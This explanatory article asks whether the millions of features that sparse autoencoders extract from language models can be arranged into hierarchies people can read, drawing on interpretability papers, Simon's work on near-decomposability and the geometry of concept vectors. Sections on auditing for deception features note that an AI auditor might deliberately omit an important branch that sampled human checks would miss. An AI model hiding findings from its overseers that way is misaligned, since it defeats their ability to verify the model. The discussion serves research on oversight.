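# Can the many features of a large language model be organised into hierarchies that people can understand?

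## What are the features of a language model, and why are there so many?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate quantities that nobody designed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these quantities represent. They usually describe a model in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is about dogs". Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features from single models, far more than a person can read. A hierarchy would arrange these features in levels, with each broad feature summarising the narrower ones beneath it, so that a reader could start at "animals" and go down to "corgis" only where the detail matters. Whether anyone can build such a hierarchy depends first on what the candidate features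 are and how researchers obtain them.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the two parts of each layer. An attention sublayer mixes information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which carries the token's information from layer to layer.

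The activation vector is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this list has 4,096 entries at each of 36 layers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026). A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is a single number. Most of the debate about whether people can read neurons is about those inside the MLPs.

Just as two numbers specify an arrow on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers specify an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Most work on features assumes that each feature has its own direction in that space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a strength. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal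 for the Wimbledon Title" to illustrate how much information a single vector has to represent. A good representation of the headline should reveal that it is about tennis, names each of the two players, describes a championship match in England and reports a decisive victory.

The definition of a feature is not settled. In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah considered several definitions and found fault with most of them. "A meaningful property that the network encodes as a direction" excludes features that humans do not understand. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it treats a detector for "cars and cats" as no less valid a feature than a detector for cars. Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but admitted that this is fuzzy. That fuzziness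 also affects hierarchies, because a tree of arbitrary mixtures such as "cars and cats" would not help anyone.

### Neurons and superposition

Labelling each neuron with one feature tends to fail as a way of reading a language model, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces observations of them to studies of image networks from 2013 onwards, and cites work from 2020 in which neurons of a small language model each fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

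The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Overlapping features interfere little as long as few are active at once, and any given text expresses only a tiny fraction of all possible concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) supposes that a model has far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. A neuron in such a network lies partly along many feature directions, so it responds to unrelated features.

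None of this is established for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and that the methods for extracting features can return interpretable results even where there is no superposition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) challenges the premise that neurons are unreadable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) also challenges it, though it still found neurons polysemantic outside their strongest activations.

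### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model. It learns a list of directions, called the dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for an entry in the dictionary and "feature" for what the model itself may represent. The distinction matters because a latent may not match a real feature.

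Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let the dictionary have M latents, with M much larger than n. The encoder gives every latent a strength:

f = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix with one row per latent, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that, in the simplest version, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of Ex is the dot product of a row of E and the vector x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This sum is large when x points in a similar direction to the row.

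A sparsity rule keeps most strengths at zero. An older rule, the L1 penalty, penalises the SAE during training in proportion to the sum of all strengths. The TopK rule keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets any strength below it to zero. The L1 penalty also lowers the strengths of latents that should be active, a side effect that TopK and JumpReLU were meant to avoid.

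The decoder then adds up the directions of the surviving latents, which are the columns of a matrix D, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. In the L1 version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Researchers report it with the reconstruction loss because either is easy to improve by making the other worse. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries have an L0 of 50 or 100. Neither term of the loss measures meaning or any relation between latents, so a plain SAE returns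 an unordered list.

In a toy example of the procedure, activation vectors have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for "about dogs", (0, 1) for "is a question" and (−0.8, −0.6) for "contains computer code". The encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, and all offsets are zero.

- A question about dogs produces the vector (2, 1). The three dot products are 2, 1 and −2.2, and the negative one becomes zero. The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), a perfect reconstruction from two of the three directions.
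- A piece of code produces (−1.6, −1.2). The dot products are −1.6, −1.2 and 2, so only the code latent survives, and 2 × (−0.8, −0.6) restores the vector exactly.
- Code about dogs, with both features at strength 2, produces (0.4, −1.2). The dot products are now 0.4, −1.2 and 0.4. The right two latents are active, but at a fifth of their true strength, and the decoder returns (0.08, −0.24).

Three features fit into two dimensions here, but two with overlapping directions distort each other's readings when they occur together. The dot product of the dog and code directions is −0.8, so a dog feature of strength 2 lowers the reading for code by 1.6. Researchers call this interference. The sparsity rule can also introduce error. Under TopK with k = 1, only the dog latent would stay active for the question about dogs, and the squared error would rise from 0 to 1.

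### How many features fit in one layer

With thousands of dimensions, a network can keep interference far smaller. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many features this allows in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). They separate two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe, a second vector whose dot product with the activation vector gives the feature's strength to within a small error ε. Linear accessibility lets the model's next layer pick out a feature in one step.

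Suppose a layer has d neurons and represents m features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, 2006 results from compressed sensing show that d of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover the features. Garg and colleagues proved that reading the features linearly requires more neurons. In that case, d of order k² log m is enough, and d must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(m/k).

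The first bound comes from choosing the directions at random in a space large enough that the dot product of any two is below ε/k. With at most k features active, interference can then change a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. The second bound holds because, in a layer that is too narrow, some probe must pick up interference from many features at once, all pushing its reading the same way.

The width required by the first bound grows with the logarithm of m, so going from a million features to a trillion only doubles it, whereas doubling the number of features active at once quadruples it. A layer's width therefore restricts how many features can be active at once much more than how many it can store. A version of the lower bound for on-or-off features still holds when the probe has an offset and a non-linear function, as an SAE's encoder does. All the bounds leave out constant factors, so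 we can't use them to calculate how many features a layer of 4,096 neurons could hold. They also concern only how many features a layer has room for, which may differ from how many it learned in training.

Feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. In an example with the features "cat" and "happy", the two directions overlap, but both features can still be read perfectly because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. This matters for hierarchies because a model could give "corgi" and "dog" similar directions, as one might expect of related concepts, and still read each separately.

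### How a latent gets a name

Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so researchers name them afterwards. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the snippets on which a latent is most active, and have a second language model write a short description based on them. To check the description, they have another model use it to predict where the latent will fire. This test is often a classification task in which guessing scores 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average of 0.866 on this scale for 100 neurons of a network built to be readable. A manual check of 20 of the network's neurons found neurons for planning verbs and for the moral at the end of a story.

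A label with a good score predicts when a latent fires, but it may not describe what the latent does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both seemed to represent "green", judging by their top snippets and the output words they made more likely. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent turned out to concern green as a numerical colour code. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

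The same team then made ten groups of three to five look-alike latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the latents by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 with only the top snippets and 0.381 when it also had information about which later latents each one influences. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the result is relevant here because most attempts at a hierarchy have to start from labels based on top snippets.

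### How large the dictionaries are

The dictionaries grew quickly at first. In 2023 Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. In 2024 the company trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) is the archival version of that work. The same year, 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

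Later work covers more layers and more models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLPs, with a total of 30 million latents across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models have 16,000 to 1 million latents. In 2026, Qwen-Scope offered 32,000 to 128,000 latents per layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with up to 1 million latents on one layer of a Gemma model.

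Even modest dictionaries, with 64,000 latents for each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, contain about 2.3 million latents in total. Many of these are near-duplicates, because dictionaries for different layers often contain latents for roughly the same concept, as McDougall and colleagues found when they tried to merge theirs.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training, so these sizes are not counts of a model's features. In 2023 Anthropic compared dictionary size to a knob for resolution. A larger dictionary gives a finer view, often with several narrow latents in place of one broad one. Peng and colleagues treat the true number of features as unknown and probably very large.

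### Three kinds of hierarchy

"Hierarchy" can mean at least three things when people apply it to features, and they are easy to confuse.

A corgi is a kind of dog, so every text about corgis is also about dogs. If a model represents both properties, the dog feature should be active whenever the corgi feature is. Peng and colleagues use this as their formal condition for a parent and a child feature. Readers need this relation to move from a summary to its details, because whatever is true of the broad entry is true of everything beneath it.

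A wheel is part of a car, but a text that mentions a wheel doesn't necessarily mention a car. It may be about bicycles, and many texts about cars don't mention wheels. The two features may still fire together often, so a method that uses only which latents occur together could put "wheel" under "car". Geography can form both part-of and kind-of hierarchies. Paris is part of France, but "mentions somewhere in Paris" is a kind of "mentions somewhere in France", because any text that does the first also does the second.

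Levels of computation differ from levels of generality. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that early studies of image networks found simple visual features in the first layers and more complex patterns in later ones. The network computes shapes from edges, so edge detectors sit in earlier layers than dog detectors, even though an edge is not a more general concept than a dog. An SAE trained on a single layer does not capture this order of processing, so a tree built from its latents alone cannot show it.

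## Would a hierarchy make millions of features understandable?

A complete explanation of a large neural network contains too much for a person to take in, and a short one leaves out things that matter. A hierarchy would keep all the detail but let the reader choose which part of it to read. This could work well for finding or explaining one thing in a model, but it works much less well for showing that the model contains nothing of a certain kind.

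### Exact explanations and readable ones

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that because a network's decision may depend on billions of weights, an explanation must either simplify them and lose accuracy or report them exactly and be little more than a copy of the network. His example is a network that uses 100 facts about a mortgage applicant to approve or reject the loan. Nobody would learn much from a list of all 100 facts and all the weights. An explanation based on the two most important facts is readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and the two alone might have led to a different decision.

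Yampolskiy supports this with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every string of N bits without losing information, because there are 2^N such strings and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. Some possible decisions therefore have no short and exact explanation. The argument doesn't show that any actual model makes such decisions.

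Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes part of the dilemma precise. He treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. The complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. His Complexity Gap Theorem is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the programming language. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

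The theorem is correct but weak. One wrong output on one strange input is enough to satisfy it, and it doesn't establish how common or serious the errors are. K(f) is also different from the size of the model's file, since a shorter program might compute the same function. There is no general way to calculate K(f).

The theorem also applies to an explanation that covers every input, but readers often need much less. Rao proves that, among explanations of the same length, the best one for inputs near a given one has, on average, no more error than the best one for all inputs, because an explanation for all inputs can also be used locally. So a full description can be as long as accuracy requires if readers can find the relevant part quickly.

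The upper levels of a useful hierarchy have to summarise what lies below them. Yampolskiy points out that one could in principle convert any neural network into a huge decision tree of "if" statements. Such a tree has levels, but people could read each statement without understanding the whole.

### The hope for organised features

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped that features would have enough structure to make such summaries possible. A large database can be understandable because its entries are organised, and he suggested that the same might be true of a network. Researchers study features because there are too many possible activation vectors to examine one by one. If there are also too many features, he argued, researchers need to find structure among the features too.

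The simplest structure he described is the feature family, a group of features that differ only in the value of some variable. Image networks have families of detectors that vary by orientation, scale or hue. Some neurons in language models seem to follow the pattern "token X in language Y". If such a family covered 1,000 words in each of 50 languages, it would have 50,000 features, but a reader could understand them from one sentence and two lists with 1,050 entries in total.

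However, this family forms a table, which is awkward to store as a tree. The tree would have to split by language first and repeat the words under each language, or split by word first and repeat the languages under each word. Olah's argument supports organising features in some way, but not necessarily in a hierarchy.

Olah also saw signs that researchers could recover the organisation from a network's weights. In image networks built with separate branches, similar neurons tended to gather in the same branch. A small follow-up experiment found a similar arrangement in the weights of networks without branches. But the main result did not hold in later layers, probably because of superposition. Olah called the ideas in his essay extremely speculative.

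### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem solving, made a much older argument for hierarchy in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He defined a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems, which are themselves made of smaller subsystems, down to some lowest level. He observed that many such systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem and weakly across subsystems. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their overall behaviour.

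His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes.

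A broad entry in a feature hierarchy would have to describe everything under it, as one thermometer reading describes a whole room. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions between cubicles, the temperature of cubicles near a wall would follow that of their neighbours on the other side, and one reading would no longer describe the room. Simon noted a similar limit of outlines, which can show relations between main parts and relations within each part, but not a relation between a detail in one part and a detail in another. In a nearly decomposable system, leaving out these relations between details loses little information.

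Simon warned that important systems that are complex but not hierarchic "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". He left open how far the world is hierarchic and how far it only looks that way because people miss the parts that are not.

Simon did give a reason to expect hierarchy, in a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One assembles each watch in a single run, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls apart. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then combines ten units at a time, so an interruption destroys only a little work. If there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimated, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long as the second to finish a watch. Complex systems that evolve from simple ones should therefore tend to be hierarchical, because non-hierarchical ones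 take too long to form.

It is unclear how well this applies to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and pausing it doesn't undo what the network has learned so far. Circuits are groups of connected features that carry out a computation, and Olah speculated that a network may need to learn simple ones before it can learn complex ones. That would be closer to the watchmaker's method, but it would produce levels of computation rather than levels of generality.

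Short descriptions also depend on redundancy. Simon observed that a structure in which no part can be inferred from another is its own simplest description. Similarly, Rao shows that an explanation of a random yes-or-no function is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs if it is much shorter than the full table of answers. He states this even for explanations nearly as long as the table, which is too strong, because storing 60% of the answers and guessing the rest gives about 80% accuracy. His proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. A language model is far from random because it has learned regularities in text, but that doesn't guarantee that it has a description people can follow.

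Later writers on complexity were less confident about hierarchy. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) suggests that many complexity theorists would now deny that social processes are commonly nearly decomposable. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers recalls that the notion of hierarchy was challenged when researchers began to apply complexity theory to organisations.

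### How much reading a hierarchy saves

If a model has ten million features and each entry in the hierarchy has ten branches, seven levels are enough, since 10^7 is ten million. To find one feature, a reader looks at ten labels, chooses one, and repeats this at each level, reading 70 labels in total. At five seconds per label, this takes about six minutes. Reading all ten million labels would take almost 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

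However, errors accumulate. If each choice is correct 90% of the time and errors are independent, a reader makes all seven choices correctly about 48% of the time (0.9^7). To reach the right feature 90% of the time, the reader would have to make each choice with 98.5% accuracy.

A tree with more branches per entry has fewer levels at which to go wrong but requires more reading. With ten million features and 90% accuracy per choice, the trade-off is:

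| Branches per entry | Levels | Labels read | Chance of reaching the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 8% |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 48% |
| 57 | 4 | 228 | 66% |
| 3,163 | 2 | 6,326 | 81% |

The lower rows are too favourable, because choosing correctly among 3,163 labels is harder than choosing between two.

A reader can also follow more than one branch. Suppose the right branch is among the reader's two best guesses 99% of the time. Following both guesses at every level raises the chance of reaching the right feature to 93%. The reader has to read 1,270 labels and check 128 features at the end, which is still a tiny part of the hierarchy. Moderately good labels are therefore enough for a reader who searches this way, provided they can recognise the right feature on reaching it.

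To explain a single decision, the reader starts from the features that were active, so they don't have to search the hierarchy. Each feature has at most six broader entries above it. But many features are active at once. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries have 50 or 100 active latents per token in every layer, about as many as the facts in Yampolskiy's mortgage example. A hierarchy could reduce such a list to a few broad entries, such as "legal language" and "requests for advice", and let the reader open the ones that seem important. The shorter list would still be a simplification, but the reader could check what it leaves out.

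### Finding something and ruling it out

Developers and regulators would also like to use a hierarchy to confirm that a model has no feature of a certain kind, such as one for deceiving the user. This is much harder than finding one example of a feature, because the search can't stop until every branch has been ruled out. They can skip a branch only if its label would show that it contained such a feature.

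A broad label in a hierarchy of kinds describes what the entries beneath it have in common, so it tends to omit what is true of only one. "Mammals" is an accurate label for a group that includes the venomous platypus, but a reader looking for venomous animals would have no reason to open it. A separate branch for venomous animals would make the search easy, but whoever builds the tree can't give every possible concern its own branch.

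Suppose that 100 features related to deception are scattered across a seven-level tree, and that each label on the path to one of them shows that the branch is relevant 99% of the time. An auditor who opens only the branches that look relevant has a 93% chance of reaching any given feature. The auditor is almost certain to find some of the features and can expect to find about 93, but the chance of finding all 100 is less than one in a thousand if the omissions are independent. If there is only one such feature, the auditor has a 7% chance of missing it and wrongly concluding that there are none.

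All this assumes that the features are in the tree. Olah suggested that researchers trying to show that "a model will never lie" might be able to enumerate a complete set of features. A July 2024 note from Anthropic explains how far away a complete set was. A dictionary that resolved 13 million features had entries for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. The note estimates that there are at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary contained, and compares the missing ones to dark matter. Some may be too rare for researchers ever to extract. A hundredfold increase would add only two levels to a ten-way tree, so it would barely slow down a search, but every missing feature would leave a gap in an attempt to certify the model.

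The post *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* raises the same difficulty. Researchers might have to understand 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of a model to show that it has no mechanism for deception. Understanding 99.99% of ten million features would still leave 1,000 unexplained. A reply in the discussion proposes running only the part that researchers understand. They would then not need to certify the unknown part, but their description of the known part would have to be good enough to do the model's work.

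Some researchers have lowered their aims for similar reasons. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move from seeking complete understanding to work it can test on today's models. A hierarchy that only helps people find features would fit this narrower aim.

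### What the hierarchy has to get right

Each label in the hierarchy must be true of everything beneath it and specific enough for readers to choose the right branch. Even a label that meets both conditions may not describe what the features do, as with Anthropic's two "green" latents.

Interactions across branches also have to be few, or simple enough for the summaries to capture. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs. A ten-way tree has about 1.1 million groups of ten siblings, with 45 pairs in each. If only interactions between siblings mattered, there would be about 50 million pairs in the whole tree, and 315 along the path from the top to any one feature.

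That is a millionfold reduction, but a tree of concepts may not provide it. Simon identified social hierarchies by who interacts with whom, whereas a tree of concepts groups features by meaning. "Corgi" and "dachshund" both belong under "dog", but the corgi feature might interact more with a feature for the British royal family than with the dachshund feature. Researchers would therefore need to measure near-decomposability in each tree.

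Finally, the levels have to be stable. If a small change to the dictionary or the training data rearranges the tree, readers can't rely on the paths they learned before, and checks of one version provide little evidence about the next. Olah also hoped that the same features would recur across models, as many seem to in image networks, so that work on one model would carry over to others. The lowest level matters less. Simon noted that the choice of elementary parts is usually somewhat arbitrary, and that physicists kept finding structure inside their "elementary" particles. Scientists can often treat a complicated part as a single unit because only its overall behaviour affects the level above.

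### The objection from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that large models meet such conditions. They regard these models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components have many weak, nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller.

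A hierarchy can be longer than a paragraph because the reader sees only ten labels at a time. Seventy labels of five words each come to about two kilobytes, and all 11 million labels in the tree would take up about a third of a gigabyte. That is still much smaller than the weights, so the labels alone can't reproduce the model, but they would work as an index to its features.

The weather example also partly supports the idea of levels. Temperature and pressure summarise the behaviour of many molecules, much as Simon's room thermometers summarise the temperatures of cubicles. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to begin with higher-level descriptions, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and they reject attempts to build these descriptions up from lower-level parts.

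Olah argues for starting from below because it is easy to find false support for a plausible idea. In an image network, the layer before the dog-head detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head so well that a researcher looking for a "dog detector" will seem to find one in that layer, even if the network hasn't formed one yet. A tree drawn up in advance would carry the same risk, since its categories could correlate with the model's features without matching them.

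*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to the general claim that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on living things. This is a good reason to expect experiments on networks to be easier, but a weaker reason to expect simple results, because researchers can have access to every number in a system and still find no short description of it. Potts also concedes that he can't point to a success story in AI safety.

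An earlier post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do may be to run it in its environment. But it also says that coarse-grained models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions in new situations, and the upper levels of a hierarchy might serve as such models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument about edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers. These situations are often the risky ones, and a summary is likely to leave them out. They also cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to follow a clear pattern in one dataset but responded to different kinds of sentences in another. A label based on the first dataset would have misled anyone studying the second. A hierarchy can keep edge cases in its lowest entries, but readers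 have to know to look there.

### Would AI readers make the hierarchy unnecessary?

People might not need a hierarchy if a language model read all ten million labels for them. In 2023, Olah cited a proof of concept by Bills and colleagues and thought there was a significant chance that AI automation would become very important to interpretability. He still preferred an analysis that people could carry out themselves, and compared automated analysis to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which people can't follow. His more practical worry was whether people could trust the AI. If they use one AI system to audit another, the auditor may share the faults they are looking for, and ways around this could make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

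An AI reader also has to report to someone, and if that person wants a short answer, the AI has to summarise millions of features, which brings back the original dilemma. Yampolskiy argues that the dilemma remains even if an AI receives the explanation, because an exact explanation would again amount to a copy of the network.

Olah also described a middle ground in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts. A hierarchy would help here because it breaks a large claim into small ones. A ten-way tree over ten million features needs about 1.1 million summaries above the lowest level, far too many for people to write, but a person can compare any one of them with the ten entries beneath it. If 300 randomly chosen summaries contain no errors, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all summaries are wrong.

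That may be good enough for a search tool, although 1% would still be about 11,000 summaries. But a random sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a single important branch that an AI had deliberately left out.

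## Do language models represent concepts in hierarchies at all?

An algorithm designed to sort features into a tree will return a tree for almost any data, so evidence that the model itself represents concepts in a hierarchy must come from other sources. These are the positions of the model's vectors, experiments that change those vectors, and theories of what training should produce. They provide fairly strong evidence that models arrange related concepts from broad to narrow, but weaker and less consistent evidence that models use this arrangement. Some concepts form circles or grids instead.

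### From a concept to a vector

The most detailed account comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, in which it chooses the next token. After its final layer, the model has one vector λ for the text so far. It also has a fixed vector γ(y), called an unembedding vector, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of writing y is

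P(y | text) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ · γ(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The dot product λ · γ(y) is the token's score, or logit. Only differences between scores matter, and each extra point multiplies the odds of one token against another by about 2.7.

Park and colleagues identify a concept with the set of tokens that have some attribute, so "animal" covers "dog", "parrot" and so on. One concept is a child of another if its tokens are a subset of the other's. Adding the vector for "animal" to λ must make animal words more probable without affecting unrelated concepts or the relative probabilities of different animals. A vector that also favoured dogs over parrots would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

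They prove that, under this requirement, the animal vector must have the same dot product with every animal word and, after a suitable choice of origin, a dot product of zero with every other word. By this measure, "cat" and "dog" count equally as animals. The shared value also gives the vector a natural length, which makes it meaningful to add and subtract concept vectors.

A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows how this works. Let "dog" have the vector (2, 2), "parrot" (2, −2) and "stone" (0, 0). The animal vector is (2, 0), whose dot product is 4 with both animals and 0 with "stone". The vector for the concept "dog" is (2, 2), whose dot product is 8 with "dog" and 0 with the others. Suppose the text so far produces λ = (1, 0.5). The scores are then:

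| Change to λ | dog | parrot | stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the animal vector (2, 0) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Add a tilted vector (2, 1) | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The animal vector raises both animals' scores by 4, so the gap between them stays at 2. The tilted vector widens the gap to 6, so it changes which animal the model will output.

The step from "animal" to "dog" is (2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. This holds in general because the step represents the contrast between dogs and other animals, and adding the animal vector must not affect that contrast. The size of the effect is the dot product of the two vectors, so the dot product must be zero. The same argument applies to the step from "dog" to "corgi", so each level of detail has its own directions, perpendicular to those above it.

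Sibling categories should form a simplex: a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. If the vectors for mammals, birds and fish lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammals against birds. If they form a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. This argument assumes that the model can produce any combination of probabilities over the categories.

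Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues first "whiten" the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting their average and rescaling them so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. They argue that this makes the vectors for two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes. Without the rescaling, the predicted right angles between levels of the hierarchy don't appear.

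### Tests on WordNet

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each covering at least 50 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, an open model from Google that represents each of its roughly 256,000 tokens as a vector of 2,048 numbers. For each concept, they searched for a direction along which its words cluster together, well away from the rest of the vocabulary.

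The researchers fitted each concept's direction on 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts that words in the concept will score 1 and other words 0. For most concepts, the unseen words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the unseen words' scores fell to about 0. This shows that the direction for a concept such as "animal" captures a property of the vectors that extends to words outside the fitted sample.

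They then calculated how adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changes the scores. Animal words gained an average of 5.1 points relative to plant words, while reptile words lost only 0.06 points relative to mammal words.

On average, the balance between reptiles and mammals hardly changed. But across individual pairs of a reptile word and a mammal word, the standard deviation of the change was 1.2 points, about a quarter of the main effect, so the vectors keep the levels apart only on average.

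Finally, Park and colleagues measured the angle between each parent's vector and the step from that parent to its child. The cosine of this angle, which is 0 for a right angle, was close to 0 across the hierarchy. Results for LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta, were largely similar. These results concern single tokens at the model's output, and the paper leaves the geometry of the inner layers open. Park and colleagues also note that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily and may be hard for an SAE to separate, whereas the vector for "animal" and the perpendicular steps from it to "mammal" and "bird" would separate cleanly. The H-SAE later built on this idea.

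### Would any set of words give the same picture?

The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that these right angles and simplices appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. In its tests, the original code produces similar plots for five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects. Animal categories also form simplices when the unembedding vectors come from an untrained model.

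Part of the explanation is that two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that typically differs from 0 by only about 0.02. Whitening pushes the vectors even closer to perpendicular. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all perpendicular, so any invented hierarchy would pass the test.

The post illustrates this with six tokens, a to f. It calls a, b and c "bleggs", and only a a "lant". If the tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1 and each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. The vector from "blegg" to "lant" is therefore perpendicular to "blegg", even though both categories are meaningless. The post uses sums instead of averages, and with sums the two vectors are not perpendicular.

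Park replied that the plot offered as evidence that joy and sadness are perpendicular doesn't include a vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for both emotions, the cosine between the sadness vector and the step separating it from joy was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle. He also agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and a second version of the paper added several.

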